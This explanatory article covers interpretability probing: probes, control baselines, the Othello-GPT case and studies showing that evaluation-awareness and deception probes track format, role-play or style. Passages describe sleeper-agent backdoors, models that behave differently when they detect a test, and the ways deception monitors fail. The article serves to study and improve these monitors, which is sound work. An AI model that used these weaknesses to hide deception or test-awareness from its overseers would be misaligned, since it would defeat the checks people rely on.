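# Choosing what to measure inside a neural network: targeted probes and broad recording

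## What can be measured inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program built from a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network does well on examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in this way to predict the next word of a text. Their makers can inspect every part of them. But Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly without knowing why it results in the behaviour they see.

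Interpretability research tries to close that gap, often by measurement. Researchers run the network on chosen inputs, record some of the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and infer what those numbers represent. They can train a probe, which is a small detector for one property chosen in advance, or, if they don't know what to look for, record internal numbers in bulk and search them for structure. Both strategies can give a clear, repeatable result about something other than what the researcher meant to measure.

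### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models share a design called the transformer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like" among its test items. The next word should be "does", not "do", because the verb must agree with "athlete" rather than "managers".

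The model first cuts the text into tokens, which here are roughly the six words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open model that Arora and colleagues studied, each list has 4,096 entries. The six vectors, one for each token position, form the starting state of the residual stream. The stream then runs through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds to it twice, once from an attention block and once from a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If r(i) stands for the stream after layer i, a(i) for the attention output and m(i) for the MLP output, then

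r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i).

The stream at any depth is therefore the original word vectors plus everything the blocks have added so far. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive structure as central because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, uses those weights to mix the values, and adds the result to the stream. In the example, the prediction comes from the last position, "like", whose vector starts with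 no information about the athlete. For the model to favour "does" because of the subject, one or more heads must carry the athlete's grammatical number to that position.

The MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list (14,336 entries in Llama 3.1 8B), applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. Each neuron contributes its activation times one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

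After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "like" into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Arora and colleagues measured the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verbs. Across four agreement tasks of this kind, that difference stayed almost intact when they held all but about 200 MLP neurons at their average values.

Each of these intermediate numbers is called an activation, and so is the whole vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so six tokens produce about 2.75 million neuron activations, not counting the activations in the attention heads or the residual stream.

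### Full access, and what it leaves open

Neuroscientists have far less access to a living brain than researchers have to a neural network. Electrodes and microscopes reach only some of the brain's neurons, and an experimenter can seldom set a chosen neuron to a chosen value. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens the data from a language model to a perfect map of a person's brain with a separate electrode for each neuron. Researchers can also overwrite any activation in the model and rerun the same input as often as they like. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call this degree of control "simply not possible in biological systems".

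Complete access to a neural network's numbers does not by itself explain how the network works. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from neuroscience. Researchers mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and their connections, but the map was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. In a neural network, the main difficulty is choosing which numbers to look at, and in what combination.

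### Why researchers look for directions

The single neuron is the obvious unit to measure first. Early work found neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but many others responded strongly to things that seemed unrelated to each other. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, with concepts sharing neurons.

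Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so the pattern (1, 1, 0) represents a cat, though no single neuron does. Such a pattern is a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron. A researcher can measure how strongly the pattern is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching entry in the pattern and adding up the results. For a text about cats, the cat pattern scores 2, and the chair pattern scores 1 instead of 0 because the two patterns share a neuron. This unwanted score is called interference. It is large with three neurons, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, and interference stays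 small if only a few concepts are active at a time.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since polysemanticity can arise even in a network with enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Cammarata, one of the researchers who built the original case for superposition, now argues against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he labels a working hypothesis. He revisits the best-known polysemantic neuron, which is in an image model and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and now thinks it detects V shapes. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the strongly positive or strongly negative end of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

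Cammarata's own 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in a different and much older model, GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

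Later work gives the revision some support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study Cammarata co-wrote at his company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used written descriptions of neurons to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the stream as well as what makes it fire, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its output in both cases is the token "John", so a good part of the dispute is about whether to count a neuron's meanings by its inputs or by its output.

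Researchers would still have reason to measure directions even if Cammarata is right about neurons. The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes meaningful. The residual stream has no comparable function acting on each coordinate, so one could rotate its coordinates, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the computation essentially unchanged. Researchers therefore have no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single entry there, and they search for directions instead.

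### Four choices in every measurement

Developers test a model before release, for instance by giving it a chance to cheat and watching what it does. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the test is a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use. A researcher might therefore want to check the model's activations for signs that it has detected the test, which requires making four choices.

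The researcher first chooses a target, which is the internal property to be measured. "Registers a test" could mean that the model's activations reflect the word "test" in the prompt, exam-like formatting, or something more abstract that is present in every kind of test and absent from real use. He and colleagues make this point about the related case of deception, arguing that researchers should ask what "lying" formally means for an AI system as well as which circuits carry it out.

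Researchers also choose a site, which consists of a component, a layer and a token position, such as the residual stream after layer 20 at the last token of the prompt. A small change of site can matter a great deal. Arora and colleagues could account for the same behaviour with about one-hundredth as many units when they used the neurons inside the MLP blocks instead of the blocks' outputs, which are only one matrix multiplication later.

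The readout turns activations into a result, such as the value of one neuron, a score along a direction, a small classifier's prediction, or the change in the model's output after someone overwrites an activation. The last step is inference, and the same result can be used to support claims of very different strength. "The activations differ between these two sets of prompts" is a modest claim. "The model represents that it is being tested" goes further, and "the model behaves well because it represents that it is being tested" goes further still and needs an experiment that changes the representation.

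To build a targeted probe, a researcher first chooses what to detect, such as whether a prompt is a test or an ordinary request. The researcher then collects labelled prompts of both kinds, picks a site in the network, and trains a classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. For a broad recording, the researcher stores activations from many sites over many inputs and breaks them into recurring parts, often with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary). Only then does the researcher ask what each part responds to. One part might be active mainly on tests. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between interpretability research that "identifies the roles of network components" and research that "identifies network components for given roles".

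A targeted probe can find only what someone chose to look for. Broad recording may reveal something unexpected, but it may miss test awareness even if the model has it.

### Five ways to measure the wrong thing

A measurement can pick up something that only correlates with its target. Suppose a probe is trained to distinguish test prompts taken from published benchmarks from ordinary prompts taken from chat logs. The benchmark prompts will be tidier and more often multiple-choice, so the probe could separate the two groups perfectly using layout alone, which is a spurious signal. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A probe is also a trained classifier, so it can rely on the same kind of shortcut.

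A property is decodable if a probe can recover it, but the network may not use it. In "The athlete that the managers like", the form of the last word ("like", not "likes") shows that there is more than one manager. A probe at that position could recover this from the word's own vector, before the first layer processes it. Yet the number of managers should not influence whether the next word is "does" or "do". Similarly, a model's activations may differ between tests and real use without that difference affecting what the model does.

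A probe tends to produce a false negative when it reads the wrong site or assumes the wrong encoding. At the position of "athlete", the model has no information from the words that follow, so no probe there can find the managers. Similarly, if only the last line of a prompt reveals that the situation is staged, a probe placed earlier will miss it. Encoding matters because most probes look for a single direction, and Barez and colleagues list several findings of representations that no single direction describes well. They also caution about positive results, since a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where refusal is represented.

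To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers alter the activations and watch how the output changes, but the intervention itself may produce the effect. Setting neurons to zero can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would cause, which is one reason Arora and colleagues used average values in their main tests. Similarly, adding a strong "test" direction to the activations may make a model write about tests even if nothing along that direction was active in the normal run. An unchanged output can also mislead, because it does not show that the part researchers removed was unused. Quanta Magazine describes cases of self-repair, in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function.

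Finally, the structure may come from the analysis tool. A sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary because it is trained to, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of its features may be illusory or have no causal role. The tools that describe neurons and features also introduce errors. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and seemed to have several other, unrelated functions. The tool had examined only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". In a search for test awareness, a tool might label a feature "model is being evaluated" based on the twenty passages that activate it most strongly, even though the feature also activates more weakly on school exams and blood tests.

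## What does a probe's accuracy show?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell test prompts from ordinary requests, and it sorts 97% of new prompts correctly. That accuracy depends on the model, the probe, the labels and the choice of prompts. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers developed ways to separate the model's effect from the other three, mostly by studying grammar and a board game. The models in those studies are now old and small, but researchers still use the baselines developed for them.

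### Making a probe

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave the method its name and its usual form. A researcher might store activations from 1,000 test prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones at the same site, then train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. The network's parameters stay fixed. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

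The most common classifier is logistic regression. For an activation vector h, it calculates

p(test | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a test prompt and y = 0 for an ordinary one, training looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

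a penalty that grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. If there are more than two classes, the probe computes a separate weighted sum for each and converts the sums into probabilities, written softmax(Wh + b).

A simpler option is to subtract one class average from the other:

u = (mean of h over test prompts) − (mean of h over ordinary prompts).

The score of a new activation is u · h, and the researcher picks a cut-off.

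Logistic regression and the difference of means can produce quite different directions. CS 221M's *Probes*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the example of students who pass a final exam. These students tend to have handed in more assignments and to have higher grades, and the two are correlated. Logistic regression is fitted only to separate the students who pass from those who fail, so it may rely on grades and even give assignments a negative weight. The difference of means points towards more assignments and higher grades, because passing students average higher on both.

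Researchers usually train a separate probe at every layer. Alain and Bengio did this with ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. A linear probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the classes wrong. The error was still 94% after the first block they measured, then fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. No layer can add information about the photograph, since each one receives only the previous layer's output, but later layers put the information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same file in hexadecimal code. The printout has at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person quickly recognize the lion.

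The final step is to test the probe on inputs not used in training. A linear probe on a 4,096-entry activation has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so it can usually fit 2,000 training prompts perfectly even if their labels are random. The researcher should also use a separate set of prompts to choose the best layer, because the highest test score among 32 layers will be partly luck.

### Why high accuracy is cheap

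High accuracy on held-out data rules out simple overfitting, but it does not show that the network learned to represent the property. Activations retain much of the input, even in an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a handwritten-digit classifier before training it, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose parameters were still random.

The probe can also compute part of the answer itself. Many researchers have used MLP probes, which put a hidden layer and a nonlinear function between the activation and the answer, much like the MLP blocks inside a transformer. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, a large enough MLP probe with enough training data could learn any task that can be learned from the sentence itself.

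To find out how much a probe can do by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on labels that mean nothing. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe marks each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If "run" drew "adverb", then every "run" counted as an adverb. No language model could have learned these tags from ordinary text, so they reasoned that a probe could get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

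selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang took their activations from the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also trained probes to find each word's grammatical head, the word it depends on. In the control version of that task, each vocabulary word was randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

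| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical head | Bilinear (a linear probe for pairs of words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical head | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

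On real parts of speech, the linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate. But the MLP also gets 92.8% on random tags, so its 97.3% on real ones is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points and removed much of its ability to memorise. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorised enough to score 71.2% on the random tags.

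Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. A linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, although its accuracy alone would suggest that it had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe must rely more on what ELMo learned.

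Selectivity has a weakness. Each word determines its own randomly assigned control label, so a probe can score well on the control task by recognising words, which the activations encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gives the task to the language model through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. Other tests in the paper indicated that the method learned little by itself, yet it scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. A high control score therefore shows that a probe could have succeeded by recognising words, but doesn't prove that it did so on the real task.

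### Information and effort

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole preference for weak probes. If probing is supposed to find out how much information activations carry about a property, they argued, then the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

T is the label and R is the activation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of the activation. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average prediction loss is never below it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex,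 and need not ask whether it "just learned the task".

Pimentel and colleagues also disputed the evidence against large probes. Hewitt and Liang had found that their MLP often mistook "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for a plural proper noun, apparently by combining the final "s" with signs of a proper noun. They took this as a hint that an expressive probe can build categories that the model does not have. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the mistake to the probe still being too weak. They also objected to penalising memorisation, since people learn words by memorising them.

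Their own argument implies that a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about the network. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations must contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same holds for any network that keeps its inputs distinct, whether or not it has learned any grammar.

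In practice no probe is perfect, so Pimentel and colleagues also compared two models in eleven languages: BERT, an early transformer whose activations depend on the whole sentence, and fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. BERT gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five languages. For labels of grammatical relations, which depend more on context, BERT's estimate was at most 12% higher. Some of BERT's part-of-speech estimates were lower than fastText's, which is impossible for true mutual information and shows how much the estimates depend on what a probe can learn from limited data.

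Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should pursue "ease of extraction", which is also the best reply to their objection. The next layer of a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation. It starts by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so it can extract a property that lies along a direction in one step. A property that takes a long calculation to recover is effectively unavailable to that layer, even if the residual stream contains the information.

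A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed a way to measure that ease in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014.

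Bob also needs the probe. In what they call the online code, he and Alice train identical copies as they go. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both train on those labels, and Alice uses the resulting probe to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels remain. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | its activations),

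where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the property is easy to extract, the probe learns it from a few examples and the later blocks cost very little. A second version, the variational code, adds the cost of sending the probe's weights to the cost of the labels, so it penalises a complicated probe directly. The two versions gave similar results.

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks with an MLP probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), while the code was shorter for the real ones (163 kilobits against 267). They tried ten probe designs on those word vectors. Accuracy was higher for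 the random tags with eight of the designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

### The Othello case

These debates leave it unclear what to do when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds. The network may encode the property in a complicated way, or the probe may be constructing it. Researchers studying a model trained on the board game Othello found a third possibility.

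In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict the next square. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when the training data excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it had not simply memorised games.

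Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the board by training a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with an error that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Adding a hidden layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7% at the best site, but on the untrained network it stayed above 25%. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't computing the board from the moves by itself. When Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a nonlinear form.

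*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model with different labels. Its probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy for mine, yours and empty, compared with 75% at best for black, white and empty. They also outperformed a nonlinear probe trained on the original labels.

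The gap arises because a disc's colour depends on a product, which a linear probe can't compute. Let m be +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe's score has the form am + bt + c. The two black cases score a + b + c and −a − b + c, and the two white cases score a − b + c and −a + b + c. Both pairs average to c, so no choice of a, b and c can put both black cases above both white ones. A hidden layer can compute the product, and the nonlinear probe evidently did something equivalent.

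Li and colleagues had therefore trained their probes to label pieces "black" or "white", while the model encoded them as "mine" or "yours". Their nonlinear probes did find the board state, but part of what they computed was the conversion from one encoding to the other. "Black" and "white" are natural labels for a person looking at a board. The model has to predict moves for both sides in turn under the same rules, so "mine" and "yours" suit its task better. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice as "projecting our preconceptions".

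Other evidence from the model supports the new labels. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, switching between odd and even positions as the turn changes. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream. After that edit, the model's list of legal moves contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 with no edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more elaborate method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same probe accuracies, from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones. It also reports that the linear probe works even on a single-layer version of the model.

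Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board explains only part of how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has simpler shortcuts for positions with few empty squares left, though editing the board representation still changes its moves in those positions.

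Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that the earlier findings might be an effect of probing itself. They trained seven language models on Othello games and looked for a linear map aligning one model's activations with another's, instead of probing for squares. They report accuracy of up to 99% without giving the procedure any matched examples, and regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board. The result shows that the models organise the game in similar ways. But models trained on the same move lists might also agree because they track moves in similar ways, so the probes and edits remain the more direct evidence about the board.

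### Reading a score today

Researchers now tend to start with a linear probe and use a more expressive one only if they have a reason to. Barez and colleagues recommend the least expressive probe that works, and urge caution when only an MLP succeeds. They cite Sutter and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm the researcher has in mind. Barez and colleagues therefore treat a good probe score as a source of hypotheses to test with other experiments.

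For some purposes, detection is enough. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference between the models' mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", without using any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The resulting direction distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) This made it an excellent detector for those models, but it reveals little about how they worked. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that triggered and ordinary activations lay so far apart that many directions would have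 separated them.

High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations at one site vary with the label in a way this kind of probe can read, on inputs like those in the test. The probe may still be relying on a spurious signal, and the network may not use what the probe finds. A low score shows even less. Linear probes for black and white pieces did poorly on Othello-GPT, and anyone who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that it had no usable representation of the board.

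A probe's accuracy should be compared with what can be achieved using less information. In Othello, always guessing that a square is empty is right about 53% of the time. Voita and Titov's probe identified parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy from ELMo's context-free word vectors, which leaves little room for the layers above to improve. A probing study should report both kinds of baseline, along with results for control labels and for an untrained copy of the network. Barez and colleagues also ask for scores at every layer and for repeated runs with different random seeds and data splits. Seeds can matter even for well-studied tasks. Voita and Titov found that changing the seed was enough to reverse which of ELMo's two contextual layers had the higher accuracy.

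The most informative control tests for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers patch it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every activation at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC points for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, so position alone cannot explain their success.

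## How does a probe come to track the wrong property?

Suppose a researcher collects 500 test prompts, 450 of them multiple-choice, and 500 ordinary prompts, 50 of them multiple-choice. A probe that detects only the multiple-choice layout will label 450 prompts correctly in each group, an accuracy of 90%. Checking the probe on held-out prompts won't expose the problem, because they have the same mix of layouts. Random control labels won't expose it either, since a probe can have high selectivity and still track layout. The researcher then gathers 500 new prompts of each kind, half of them multiple-choice, so that layout no longer predicts whether a prompt is a test. The same probe now labels 250 prompts correctly in each group, which is 50% accuracy, the same as chance.

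A simple model of the activations explains why training produces such a probe. Suppose every multiple-choice prompt adds a vector f to the activation, and every test prompt adds a vector c, whatever its layout. In the first collection, the difference between the two group averages is

u = c + (0.9 − 0.1)f = c + 0.8f.

If layout changes the activations much more than testing does, f is longer than c, and u points mostly along f. Logistic regression could give f less weight, but that would improve the fit only slightly when f already separates most of the training prompts. In the second collection, the f terms cancel, so u = c.

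### Tests that look like tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers have usually looked for it with linear probes trained on benchmark questions and chat prompts. Some of these probes worked on new datasets, but those datasets tended to have the same correlation between a prompt's layout and whether it was a test.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format with a crossed design, which combines each context (test or ordinary use) with each format (benchmark layout or free-form text). The tests in benchmark layout came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard sets of exam-style questions. The ordinary free-form prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT prompts as benchmark items to get ordinary requests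 in benchmark layout, and used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about dialogues, as free-form tests.

Devbunova trained logistic-regression probes on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token, using only the benchmark questions and the free-form ShareGPT prompts. Devbunova matched the lengths of those two groups so that the probes could not rely on length. The table shows the share of each group that the layer 24 probe labelled as tests.

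| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark layout | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Free-form text | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The probe is almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt in its training data, but its accuracy across all four groups, weighted equally, is 51%. The figures were nearly the same at other layers. Devbunova then had the ShareGPT prompts rewritten in a formal academic tone but kept them free-form. The probe labelled about 0% of them as tests, so it was responding to the template rather than the tone. The rewriting model had also filled in answers to some benchmark-style items, and removing those answers raised the share labelled as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%.

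Some of these errors are debatable. Real users seldom supply four answer options labelled A to D, so a person might also take the rewritten requests for a test. The first line of a MuTual dialogue gives little sign that it comes from a test set, and Devbunova calls it only an approximation. But a probe that relies on layout will miss realistic tests, which matter most for safety. When given 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections written to test models' safety, this probe labelled none of them as tests.

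The study shows that a probe trained on benchmark questions and chats can score close to 100% without detecting context at all. Llama may still have evaluation awareness, since the study used only linear probes and Devbunova notes that the model might represent the context in a nonlinear or distributed way. The study also covers only one model.

Models' own answers also depend on format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had open models classify Devbunova's crossed prompts as tests or ordinary use. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.644 on a separate set of chat transcripts but 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts.

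Nayan and colleagues are more optimistic about probes. They trained one on questions that ask a model whether its developers are overseeing it, then tested it on reworded versions of held-out questions. The rewording cut Gemma 2 9B Instruct's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that the internal signal does not depend on format. This test is weaker than one that varies format and context independently, because the two kinds of question may also differ in subject matter, and rewording preserves that difference.

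### What deception probes respond to

Deception is harder to label than testing, and most deception probes learn from models that researchers have told to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reuses a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The researcher supplies the same factual statement as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the reply. It uses every token of the reply except the last five, so its input might cover "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that makes the statement true or false. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probes had AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests.

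The recipe prevents the probe from using the words of the reply, but not from using anything else that comes with an instruction to be deceptive, such as associations with villains or fiction. To find out whether this mattered, *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the original probes on falsehoods that mislead nobody. Both probes read Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was trained on the paired instructions and the other on role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

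The probes wrongly flagged 87–100% of replies that were sarcastic, counterfactual, part of a "wrong answers only" game, or lines recited by an actor in rehearsal. They wrongly flagged less than 36% of replies in which the model paraphrased or translated someone else's lie, or spoke as an alien new to Earth. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of replies, and the one trained on paired instructions flagged 4%.

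False content alone cannot explain this pattern. A recited excuse and a translated excuse can be equally false, but the probes flagged far more of the recited ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to role-play, factual errors or deception as a topic, and cannot distinguish these from an intent to deceive.

Two details complicate the comparison. In the alien example that Gupta and colleagues print, the model correctly names Russia as the largest country, so some of the alien replies may have contained no falsehood. The probe trained on paired instructions learned from replies without their last five tokens but was tested, like the others, on whole replies, and this difference may have caused some of its errors.

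Probes with the same name can also have different targets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which examines eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes, points out that some so-called deception probes learn from data that effectively make them lie detectors. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones is working as trained when it flags a sarcastic falsehood, but its output is not evidence of deception.

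Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and the other for false ones. Linear probes at the last token of the reply separated the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked for answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, formal prose and sarcasm, and the same probes did much worse:

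| Model size | Original answers | Average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

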